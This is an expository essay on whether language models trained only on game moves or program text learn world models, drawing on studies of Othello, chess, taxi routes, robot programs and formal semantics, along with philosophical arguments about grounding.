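Two transcripts are equivalent if exactly the same lists of moves can legally follow them. If L is the set of legal transcripts, complete or partial, and x is any list of further moves, then

s₁ ~ s₂ if, for every x, s₁x is in L exactly when s₂x is in L

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, concerns machines that read a string one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a finite number of states they are in. The smallest such machine that recognises the legal strings has one state for each class of equivalent histories. Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this theorem into a test for language models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024).

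In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. For example, playing C5, C6 and D6 as the first three moves gives the same board as playing them in the opposite order.

| Transcript so far | Disc that just flipped | Black holds | White holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 |
| C5, C6 | D5 | C5, D4, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| C5, C6, D6 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 |
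| D6 | D5 | D4, D5, D6, E5 | E4 |
| D6, C6 | D5 | D4, D6, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| D6, C6, C5 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 |

The disc on D5 flips on every move. C5 traps it against E5, C6 traps it against E4, and D6 traps it against D4. Both orders end with the same board and White to move, so the two transcripts are equivalent. White can reply with C4 or E6, and a perfect predictor of legal moves must predict exactly those two replies after either transcript.

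After the one-move transcripts "C5" and "D6", White has the same three replies, so a perfect predictor can give the same answer for both. The transcripts are still not equivalent, because "C6, D6" can follow the first but not the second, where the D6 square is already occupied. A perfect predictor therefore has to give different answers after "C5, C6" and "D6, C6".

The theorem does not require a predictor to track the whole board. Nothing can follow a finished game, so all finished games are equivalent, whoever won. When one square is left, the prediction depends only on whether either player can legally fill it. This might partly explain why probes read the board less accurately late in the game. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network does not need a perfect board by then or struggles to compute one.

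### What does not follow

The theorem constrains a predictor's outputs but implies much less about its internal workings. A lookup table with an entry for every legal transcript would predict perfectly. Its entries for the two orders above would match, but nothing in the table would connect them or represent the disc on D5. The Othello network is not such a table, but the example shows that any argument from prediction to encoding also needs a premise about limits on memory or on what training can find.

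The answer also depends on the kind of network. A recurrent network can access earlier tokens only through a fixed-size memory that it carries from one token to the next. If it predicts perfectly, its memory after C5 must differ from its memory after D6, because its later predictions depend on the difference. A transformer can look back at the earlier moves, so it can distinguish inequivalent transcripts by keeping the moves, and it does not have to represent equivalent ones identically. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, its last vectors after the two three-move transcripts will almost surely differ, even though the board is the same.

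A transformer also doesn't have to update a stored board. Nanda and colleagues point out that applying each move's flips to the previous board would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the Othello network has eight. Information about flips still affects its predictions. When they removed the direction that marks a disc as just flipped, the network's predicted moves largely fitted a board on which that disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.486 errors, compared with 1.686 without the edit. But the network has to work out the position afresh from the history at each move. In principle, it could also work out the legal replies from the moves without computing a board.

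Even if a network computes the board, it can predict well without storing the board in a form that a linear probe can read. The linear format that researchers found for "mine" and "yours" is therefore a fact about the network that doesn't follow from its good predictions.

### Nearly perfect prediction

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the right next tokens after every history, it also allows exactly the right continuations of any length. But a model can be nearly right about next tokens without encoding the state. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into any column that is not full until they have filled the board. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh stores nothing about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

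The Othello network is also not quite perfect. Its most probable move is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions, but that measure ignores the probabilities it gives to other moves. *From States to Dynamics* adds up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves, and finds that the average total rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. For *compression*, they take two histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations from the model after the first, and check whether the model accepts them after the second. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 0.01, and a single rejection counts as a failure for that pair. For *distinction*, they take two histories that lead to different states and look for continuations that are legal after only the first. Recall is the share of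 these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts after only the first history that are in fact legal after only the first.

They applied the tests to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, and to new transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave the start and destination, followed by turns such as "north" and "east". The map had 4,580 intersections.

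| Network trained on | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The taxi networks did very well on ordinary measures. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A linear probe read the current intersection from that network 91% of the time, yet the network failed the compression test for nine states in ten. So a probe can succeed on a network that does not treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

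The network trained on random routes would have scored 100% on compression if the test had covered only one turn ahead, because its inconsistencies appeared further along the route. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by its directions, they had to add streets that pointed the wrong way and flyovers that do not exist. They got a much cleaner map from true routes with errors added at the same rate, so occasional slips with a correct map do not explain the network's errors.

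The compression test is strict, and the score of zero for championship games probably makes that network look worse than it is. With a cut-off of 0.01, a move with a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other counts as a failure. The network also learned to predict strong players' moves, whereas the theorem is about which moves are legal. The order of moves leading to a position may reflect the players' skill or the openings they know, so a network might predict human play better by treating the two orders differently.

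A second experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones and counted how often the network still produced a legal game. The championship network always produced one when no moves were replaced, but only 66% of the time when 1% were replaced at random, and 5% of the time when 10% were. The network trained on random games never fell below 96%, even when the replacements were the legal moves to which it assigned the lowest probability. The taxi networks showed the same pattern. With 10% of turns replaced at random, the network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 8% of the time, while the one trained on random routes always produced one.

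### Learning something new from a few examples

A network might encode the state but use it only for prediction. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper that Vafa also led, tests this by giving trained networks a new task with too few examples to determine the answer. How a network extrapolates from those examples shows which inputs it treats as similar.

For Othello, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves in different orders, so that a network could not do well by checking which squares players had used. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and examined its predictions for the rest. They did this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalises by board should give the same prediction for two transcripts that reach the same board, and should often give different predictions for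 transcripts that reach different boards. The researchers scored both properties, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative.

| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello games first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning to predict legal moves had not made the transformer any more likely to generalise by board. The paper suggests that it was grouping boards by their legal next moves instead. The second score was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards whose legal moves differed. All four other kinds of network in the study showed a gap in the same direction. When the researchers trained a network to write out the board, its mistakes often left the set of legal moves unchanged. They wrote that it recovered "enough of" the board to determine the legal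 next moves.

Another result in the same paper suggests otherwise. The researchers trained networks to say whether Black or White had more discs, which depends on the colour of every disc. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one with no earlier training. You can't tell who is ahead from a list of legal moves, so the first network probably used more knowledge of the board than predicting legal moves requires. It seems fairer to say that this knowledge helps with some new tasks than that the network never uses it.

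The paper's results on planets count more strongly against the idea that prediction forces a network to find the underlying state. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

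A light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a network could predict orbits well without encoding that mass, although the force depends on it. This cannot fully explain why the formula was wrong. The researchers had given the network two of the forces from every system in the test, and the formula was still wrong when they tried systems of two bodies with similar masses.

### Many local rules

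*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* examined how the Othello network computes its moves. It tried to predict the activity of individual neurons from the board using at most four successive questions, such as whether a certain square is empty. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers. Many of those 913 respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

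To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers switched off those for one such line. For squares outside the central sixteen, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, and in 8% of positions where a different line made it legal. Because the effect is incomplete, the paper concludes that the network has other ways of predicting the same moves. It also cites work on mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and do not fit simple rules.

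One neuron found in earlier work responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who moved. This is often right, but the move captures B4 and C4 only if they hold the opponent's discs and D4 holds one of the mover's own. The neuron responds whether or not these conditions hold, so other parts of the network have to correct it when it is wrong.

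A network can use rules of thumb and still have a world model, though some researchers take such findings to mean that it has only the rules. Some of these rules help to compute who owns which disc, and others use that information to find legal moves. A conventional Othello program also checks one line after another, and a network that does these checks in parallel would need separate parts for different lines. The local rules do count against the idea that the network found one short, general procedure that is correct in every position. They also suggest why a network could be right in nearly all ordinary games and still fail in unusual ones.

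### Chess models against an adversary

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such failures in chess. They trained 24 models on random games, human games or games played by chess engines. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

In the adversarial test, each model played Black from 1,000 openings. Its opponent always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the model made an illegal move at any point in the game.

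No model passed. The one trained in the usual way on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of games against this opponent, and in 67.3% against an opponent that moved at random. The attack worked much less often on a model trained on 16 million human games, unless the game started with random legal moves. It succeeded 66.7% of the time after 20 such moves and 86.4% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that this model had seemed reliable because its moves tend to lead games back to familiar positions.

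The model has many chances to fail in each game, so these figures are compatible with a very low error rate per move. But a program that applied the rules to an accurate board would never fail, whoever it played.

The models' mistakes did not usually match mistakes in the board that a probe recovered. In one attack, the opponent chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. The model trained on ten million random games then made illegal moves, but only 14.4% of them would have been legal on the probe's board. The probe's board correctly showed the rest to be illegal. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the recovered board plays no causal role in most of their models.

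That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their probes read the last layer, after which the model only has to turn its vector into a prediction. Earlier layers might already have used the board, and Karvonen's edits to chess networks suggest that they sometimes do. The results better support the claim that these models do not rely on the board consistently.

### The objector's dilemma

The objector must decide whether good prediction forces a network to encode the state and work from it. If it does, it is hard to explain why networks with nearly perfect predictions treat two routes to the same place differently, or make illegal moves after a few unusual moves. If it does not, finding an accurate representation of the board that controls a network's moves is evidence about the network beyond its predictive accuracy. P(finding | form only) is then no longer close to 1, so the finding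 can change the odds.

Probes did find the state in several of the networks that failed, and an objector might cite this to avoid the choice. But it shows only that the state is recoverable. The Othello interventions also showed that changing the encoded state changes the moves the network predicts.

The objector's best reply is to weaken the premise and say that nearly perfect prediction needs only an approximate state, accurate in the positions that training covers and in the respects that affect the next token. This explains the networks' failures well. Championship games and shortest routes cover a narrow range of situations, and networks trained on them break down outside it. Networks do much better when trained on random games and random routes, which cover far more situations. The weaker premise also fits the networks' tendency to group boards by their legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg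 likewise expect many networks to combine a partial world model with rules of thumb.

The weaker premise, though, no longer predicts everything researchers found. The network trained on random Othello games encodes almost the whole board, including many discs that do not affect which moves are legal next. An objector can say that using one board is the most efficient way to handle so many different games, which may well be true. But that is a claim about what training tends to produce, and the results from championship games, taxi routes and chess show that high accuracy alone does not establish it. Researchers had to look inside the Othello network to learn that it encodes the board.

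## Keeping the text and changing the rules

A game's moves determine the board only together with an update rule. This is easy to overlook in the experiments described so far because the rules of each game never changed. The network is given lists of moves but not the update rule, and it has to learn some way to account for those moves.

Suppose two players start from the usual Othello position and use the usual test for a legal move, but remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. If Black opens with C5, the disc on D5 turns black in Othello and disappears in the altered game.

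| After Black plays C5 | Othello | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | black | empty |
| Black holds | C5, D4, D5, E5 | C5, D4, E5 |
| White holds | E4 | E4 |
| White's legal replies | C4, C6, E6 | C4, E6 |

White cannot play C6 in the altered game because that move has to trap a black disc on D5. If players choose at random among their legal moves, C6 follows C5 a third of the time in Othello and never in the altered game. A large collection of transcripts therefore reflects the rule, even though the rule isn't written in any of them.

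Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of both games, without labels. Even a reader who knows both sets of rules cannot tell whether D5 is black or empty after C5. The transcript leaves one bit of uncertainty about that square, so the objection's first premise is false there. If White replies with C6, the game must be Othello. If White replies with C4, the odds are three to two in favour of the altered game, because White plays C4 half the time there and only a third of the time in Othello.

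### One network, two games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of this kind. They define a game by its starting position, its test for legal moves and its update rule, and compare ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three variants.

| Game | Start | Legal moves | What happens to trapped discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | usual | must trap a disc | all flip |
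| NoMidFlip | usual | must trap a disc | only the outermost two in a line flip |
| DelFlank | discs spread out | next to one of the player's own discs | all leave the board |
| Iago | usual | must trap a disc | all flip, but each token stands for a different square |

DelFlank resembles the altered game above, but it also changes the starting position and the test for legal moves.

The networks had the same eight-layer design as the original Othello network. Some trained on 20 million transcripts of one game. Others trained on 40 million, half from each of two games, and nothing in a transcript named the game. Chawla and colleagues scored the predictions with

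α = 1 − D(P ‖ Q) / D(P ‖ uniform)

Here P is the best possible prediction, Q is the network's prediction, and D measures how far one distribution is from another. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that gives every move the same probability scores 0. Every mixed network scored at least 0.98 on both of its games.

The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each game's board and swapped them. Adding the Classic probe's direction for "mine" on C3, for example, changed the network's predictions in a DelFlank game almost as well as adding the DelFlank probe's own direction. The same was true of NoMidFlip, which is less surprising because its boards mostly agree with Classic ones. In DelFlank, a capture empties a square instead of changing its owner, yet the network seems to record ownership in much the same way as in Classic. If it had learned unrelated token statistics for the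 two games, there would be no obvious reason for the directions to be interchangeable.

Iago keeps the rules and changes the convention that links tokens to squares. The token for C5 in Classic might stand for H2 in Iago. The two probes' directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, which turns all the directions without changing the angles between them, the similarity was 0.98. The same procedure raises the similarity of random directions to 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has many degrees of freedom for aligning 192 directions.

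Chawla and colleagues also estimated one rotation for the whole network's activity and applied it as the network read new Classic games. When they did this at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it scored −2.9 on those moves, far worse than uniform guessing.

This shows that the network uses one format for both vocabularies, but it is weak evidence against the objection. A rotation could also turn one stored list of moves into another, so a network without a board might pass the same test. The games with different update rules are more informative, because in them the same list of moves can lead to two different boards.

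### Transcripts that are legal in both games

Classic and NoMidFlip diverge only when a move traps at least three discs in a line. Many transcripts are therefore legal in both games but lead to different boards. For such a transcript s, the best prediction for the next move x is a weighted average over the games g:

P(x | s) = Σ P(g | s) × 1[x is legal in g] / (number of legal moves in g)

The bracket equals 1 if the move is legal and 0 otherwise. In the C5 example, with both games equally likely, C6 has probability ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, while C4 and E6 have probability 5/12 each. To predict well, a network has to account for both boards and how likely each game is.

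The mixed network mostly used one representation of the board and added a separate signal about the squares on which the games disagreed. A component in the fourth layer produced a strong signal for those squares (2.16 on average) and almost none for the rest. An attention head in the fifth layer then passed information about the game to later layers. Up to the fourth layer, a linear probe estimated which game was in progress no better than it did from the moves themselves. From the fifth layer on, its estimates were about 90% accurate.

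To test whether the network used this signal, Chawla and colleagues edited it on transcripts that were legal in both games. They then measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in Classic. This share was 48% without an edit, 68% when they pushed the signal towards Classic, and 1% when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip. A similar edit to another attention head in the fifth layer had no effect. The transcripts were the same each time, so the tokens alone cannot explain which rule the network applied.

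The network behaved differently when the two games were Classic and DelFlank. A random DelFlank game soon includes a move that Classic forbids. Of 20 million such games, the researchers expected about 19,500 to still be legal in both at move 5 and about 19 at move 10, so a long transcript that is legal in both is almost certainly from Classic. On these transcripts, fifth-layer probes read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the network towards DelFlank at the second layer raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

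The moves determine the DelFlank board under DelFlank's rules just as they determine the Classic board under Classic's rules. The network mostly kept the board that was useful for prediction. An objector can accept this, since the second premise covers only what a good predictor needs, but it means that training determined which board the network kept. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games and trained each network once, so other mixtures may produce other solutions.

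### Programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard left the model unchanged and changed the rule that a probe had to learn. They worked with the text of computer programs, whose formal semantics specify what each command does to the state of the machine. Researchers can keep a program's text and give its commands new meanings, which is much harder to do with English.

The programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. The five commands move the robot forward, turn it right, turn it left, put down a marker and pick one up. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids and the five final grids, one token per square, followed by the program. The texts did not include the intermediate grids.

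A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict these texts. Given five new pairs of starting and final grids, it wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time. During the first half of training, it often repeated itself and got only about 10% of tasks right. At one point it answered every task with nine commands to pick up a marker.

As the model wrote its programs, the researchers saved its vectors and trained probes to read the direction the robot faced, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2%, one with a single hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%. They saved each vector just before the model wrote the command, so part of the task was to predict that command. For the state one command earlier, the scores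 were slightly higher, at 64.4%, 83.6% and 85.6%.

The model could not have memorized all these states from training. Every training program had at least six commands, so no final grid showed the result of a shorter program. After one to five commands, the largest probe still read the robot's direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time.

But the nonlinear probes did much better than the linear one, so they might have been carrying out the commands themselves. Melanie Mitchell had the same worry about the first Othello results.

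### Teaching a probe the wrong meanings

Jin and Rinard tested this possibility in four steps:

1. They kept the programs that the model had written and the vectors it had produced while writing them.
2. They ran the same programs from the same starting grids, but with different meanings for the commands. This gave a new set of intermediate states for the same text.
3. They trained a new probe of the same design to read the new states from the old vectors.
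4. They compared its accuracy with that of the original probe.

If the vectors contain only a record of the text, both probes have to learn what the commands do, and the new meanings should be as easy to learn as the old ones. If the vectors already contain the robot's original states, the new probe has to work from states that follow the wrong rule, so its accuracy should be lower. A control task with random labels could not test this, because it would destroy the connection between one command and the next.

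One set of new meanings swapped left and right. The other scrambled all five commands. For example, "turn right" meant "move forward" and "move forward" meant "turn left". Suppose a robot facing north receives the commands "turn right" and "move forward", with no obstacles nearby. It ends up one square east under the original meanings and one square west under the swapped ones. Under the scrambled meanings, it moves one square north and then turns to face west.

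| Probe | Original meanings (%) | Left and right exchanged (%) | All commands scrambled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings. But the largest still reached 76.1% on the scrambled ones, so a powerful probe can evidently do much of the interpretation itself. The test supports the narrower claim that the probe does not do all of it.

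In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) later found two faults in this test. The model's input included the final grids while it wrote, and those grids showed where the robot ends up under the original meanings, which may have helped the original probe. The scrambled meanings also changed the marker commands into turns, so the new probe had to track more changes of direction. Part of the drop in accuracy could have come from this harder task.

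They corrected the first fault by using random programs and replacing each final grid with a copy of the starting grid. They corrected the second by exchanging meanings only among the two turns and the move. The altered language is the original with three names exchanged, so it should be no harder to learn. The original meanings still had an advantage. For states that training could have shown as final grids, it was about 12 percentage points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For states reached after fewer or more commands than those, it was about 4 points with one hidden layer and 7 with two.

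When Jin and Rinard exchanged only left and right, the advantage was about zero. They say this is because the two sets of states are similar, since the robot usually follows a mirror image of its original path. That seems plausible, because a probe can easily reflect a path the vectors already contain. But it also means the small drops in the middle column of the table are poor evidence.

The corrected test therefore rules out the idea that the probe supplies all the interpretation, but it does not show that the model relies on the robot's states when it writes a program. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls this an open question that the experiments were not designed to answer. The Othello experiments provide better evidence on that point because they involved editing the states.

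### When the prompt states the rules

An objector could try to rescue the first premise by putting the rules into the input. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models with prompts that each contained a program in a small C-like language and formal rules for running it. The models had to give the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, the rules gave the usual meanings to symbols from a rare script.

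The table shows some of the results for short programs adapted from human-written code, with the rules in one of the study's two notations.

| Percentage correct | No rules given | Usual rules | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 |

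The program and the rules in the prompt together fix the answer, so the first premise holds. Yet several models usually gave a different answer. They could match most of the formal rules to descriptions in English, so they had not simply failed to read the notation. They also handled unfamiliar symbols better than familiar ones with new meanings. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that many models relied on the meanings they had learned in training.

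*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in open-source coding models on a simpler task. The models only had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. If "/" and "*" swap meanings, "x / 0" runs normally and "x * 0" causes an error.

In these cases, the model computes a different state from the one the input determines. A model can apply a rule from its training even when the input states a different one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that not every model does this, at least on short programs. On much longer, machine-generated programs, its accuracy fell from 69% with the usual rules to 26% with exchanged meanings. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

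### Where the rule came from

The objector still has a good reply, which is to revise the first premise to say that the corpus fixes the rule, and that the rule and the preceding tokens then fix the state. The grids in Jin and Rinard's training texts were strings of tokens, and the model could learn what "turn right" does only from how those strings related to the commands. MetaOthello's networks likewise learned their update rules from lists of moves. On this version of the premise, the model infers the rule, like the state, from form alone.

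This reply is hard to reconcile with Bender and Koller's view that a learner can get meaning from unit tests only if its developers have equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's starting and final grids work much like unit tests, and their model was not equipped to interpret them, yet it learned something about what the commands do by predicting tokens. The result does not apply to Bender and Koller's Java example, which includes no inputs or outputs.

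The revised premise can also fail, because different rules may fit the same texts. In Jin and Rinard's example, the command to put down a marker sends the robot to a random square. The next command, "turn right", brings the robot back, puts down the marker and turns the robot. A program with those two commands in that order produces the same final grid as it would under the ordinary rules, but the state between the commands is different.

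A larger corpus would exclude that particular rule. But the training texts never showed the state after fewer than six commands, so they were compatible with rules under which early commands work differently from later ones. The advantages of 4 and 7 points in the corrected test came from states that the corpus left open in this way, and they favoured the ordinary rule. If a network treats a command the same way wherever it occurs, it can extend what it learned from later commands to earlier ones. The assumption that commands work the same way throughout is reasonable, but the texts do not establish it. It comes from the network's design and training.

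## Whether a board game has a world beyond its moves

In all these experiments, the rules determine which state a list of moves or commands leads to. In a board game, the rules also seem to be what makes an arrangement of discs a position. If a game consists only of rules and moves, a network that recovers the position may not have learned about anything outside the text.

### What a position is

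In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) defines a formal system by its pieces, its starting position and the moves it allows in each position. He calls such systems digital, which for him includes being self-contained, so a fire in the building makes no difference to a game. It also includes having perfectly definite positions and allowing a player to check in a finite number of steps whether a move is legal. The Open University's *4.1.1 Formal systems*, a course text that follows Haugeland, illustrates definite positions with chess, where a knight near the edge of a4 is on a4 as fully as one in the centre.

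In a later book, *Artificial Intelligence* (1985), Haugeland contrasts chess with billiards. In billiards, a shift in a ball's position too small to see can decide whether a later shot goes in, so even a record of every ball's position to the nearest millimetre would omit something that affects play. A chess record omits details such as the angle at which the pieces stand, but nothing that affects which moves are legal. Haugeland writes that a digital system needs ways of producing and identifying pieces that can succeed "absolutely, totally and without qualification" (quoted in Indiana University's *Some quotes from John Haugeland's ‘Artificial Intelligence’*). A list of moves can therefore determine a chess position, while an ordinary list of shots cannot determine where the balls lie.

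The same game can be played with very different objects. Haugeland describes a solitaire game in which a player jumps one peg over another into an empty slot and removes the jumped peg. His equivalent game uses two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral.

| Peg game | Domino game |
|---|---|
| Slot D2 holds a peg | Domino D2 is in the start basket |
| Slot D4 is empty | Domino D4 is in the finish basket |
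| The peg in D2 jumps over D3 into D4 | D2, D3 and D4 each move to the opposite basket |

Every position and move in the game played with pegs has a counterpart in the game played with dominoes, a relation Haugeland calls formal equivalence. A position is therefore what an arrangement of pegs and its counterpart in dominoes have in common, rather than a particular arrangement of wood or plastic.

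### A chess game by post and a disc on a café table

Suppose two people play chess by post. Each keeps a board at home, and a player moves by writing something like "f1b5" in a letter. If one of the boards gets knocked over, its owner sets it up again from the letters, and nobody thinks the game has changed. The game would have a position even if neither player owned a board. Writing "f1b5" is itself the move, not a report of a move made somewhere else.

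Suppose two people play Othello while a friend writes down the moves. They set up the board as Li and colleagues did, with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. Then someone's sleeve accidentally flips that disc back to white. The record is still "C5", so a model given this record still represents the disc as black.

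If the players notice, they will turn the disc back, because they trust the record over the table. If they don't notice, White may play D3, which appears to trap the black disc on D4 against the white one on D5. But D5 is officially black, so D3 traps nothing and is illegal. A good model would have given the move almost no probability, and the transcript contains no information about the sleeve. So there is a physical board beyond the moves, but the model's state follows the official position even when the discs don't match it.

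Under the World Othello Federation's rules, a player who turns over a disc by mistake may correct the error only until the opponent moves. After that the disc stays as it is, so two games with the same recorded moves can be in different positions. This cannot happen in the computer-generated games that most of the Othello experiments used, because the program never turns the wrong disc.

### Two conclusions from a closed world

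In those computer-generated games, only the rules and the moves matter. An admirer of the Othello network can therefore conclude that it has grasped everything in its world, while an objector can conclude that it learned only form, because the games contain nothing else.

The Open University's *4.1.4 Interpreted automatic formal systems* supports both answers to this question. According to the text, a knight's only meaning in chess comes from what the rules allow a player to do with it, so the piece could just as well look like a beetle or Batman. If so, a network that handled the knight correctly would have nothing more to learn from a horse-shaped piece. But the text also says that chess is not an *interpreted* system, meaning one whose symbols stand for things outside it.

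One example of an interpreted system uses fourteen letters. A rule turns "aka" into "aka ce", which looks pointless until the letters are read as digits and arithmetical operators. The letters can be matched to these digits and operators in over 87 billion ways. Under the right matching, "aka ce" reads as 7 + 7 with the answer 14, while another matching makes it 0 + 0 with the answer 24, which is well formed but false. Chess has no counterpart to this, because a move can be illegal but not false.

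Haugeland writes that meaning has to do with the outside world and is no part of a self-contained formal system. This seems to favour the objector, but it describes one way of looking at a system and doesn't establish that a position is a feature of the text. Haugeland says the same of logic and mathematics, which he calls "all equally meaningless" when considered only as formal systems, and he allows that their meaning is very important from other points of view.

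The admirer's conclusion goes too far because a game usually has a goal. If the player with *fewer* discs won at Othello, a program choosing random legal moves would produce the same transcripts, and training on them would produce the same network, so the network cannot have learned which player wins. Haugeland treats goals as optional, so an admirer could say that the network has at least mastered the formal system, though most players would still say that someone who doesn't know how to win doesn't know the game.

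Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even perfect tracking of a closed system can fall short of understanding it. They call the Othello study a landmark, but borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter to show what it leaves out. A network of falling dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and one domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either, but a better explanation is that 641 is prime.

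Othello has simpler facts of this kind. A disc in a corner can never change colour, because an opponent can't trap it between two discs. A network could represent every corner disc correctly without representing that reason. Gupta and Pruthi consider adding facts such as "641 is prime" to the list of states that a world model tracks, but think this would make the idea harder to test. Their argument implies that finding the board in a network is not enough to show that the network understands why the game works as it does, but they don't claim that AI systems lack understanding.

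The objector's conclusion is also too strong, because a position is neither a mark nor a list of marks. It is also more than a way of grouping transcripts by which moves can follow, as an objector might define it. That grouping puts all finished games together, although they end in different positions, and it leaves out the edited boards that no legal game can reach.

Othello does have something beyond its moves, but it is only a structure that the rules define. It lacks the independent existence of a physical disc on a table.

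### Could a network refer to a position?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) suggest that games have worlds of their own outside language, and that a model trained on a game's moves might come to refer to its pieces and positions. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for carrying that information.

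The first condition is easier to meet than it may seem. A program that generates random Othello games normally keeps a board in the computer's memory and checks it before each move. That board affects every token in the transcript but isn't part of the transcript. In human games, the players looked at real boards or pictures of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been in contact with it, because their words depend on other people's contact with it. A network trained on championship games has a similar indirect link to the discs.

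The second condition is harder to meet. Training rewards the network for predicting the next token, so success and failure seem to depend only on the text. A critic can say that the network's states have only *relational grounding*, meaning that any content they have comes from their relations to other representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from any ultimate function it serves by predicting them. If training preserved certain states because they tracked the board and so improved prediction, tracking the board could be their function. A state that represented a black disc as white would then be wrong, even if the next prediction happened to be right.

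In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say this argument is most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games. They describe it as more tentative than their main argument, which relies on models being further trained for qualities such as factual accuracy.

The obvious reply is that the world of the game is made of the same rules that generate the text. A position in a computer-generated game cannot differ from what its transcript implies, whereas facts about uranium can turn out differently from what everyone has written. This difference is real, but the network can still misplace a disc, and the rules determine that this is a mistake.

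The peg and domino games raise a more serious difficulty. A network trained on transcripts such as "D2 to D4" would fit both games, so its internal structure alone could not make it refer to pegs. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure is not enough in ordinary cases. They could appeal to history, since the transcripts may have come from people playing with pegs. On that view, though, two identical networks trained on identical text could refer to different things, and no probe or intervention would reveal the difference.

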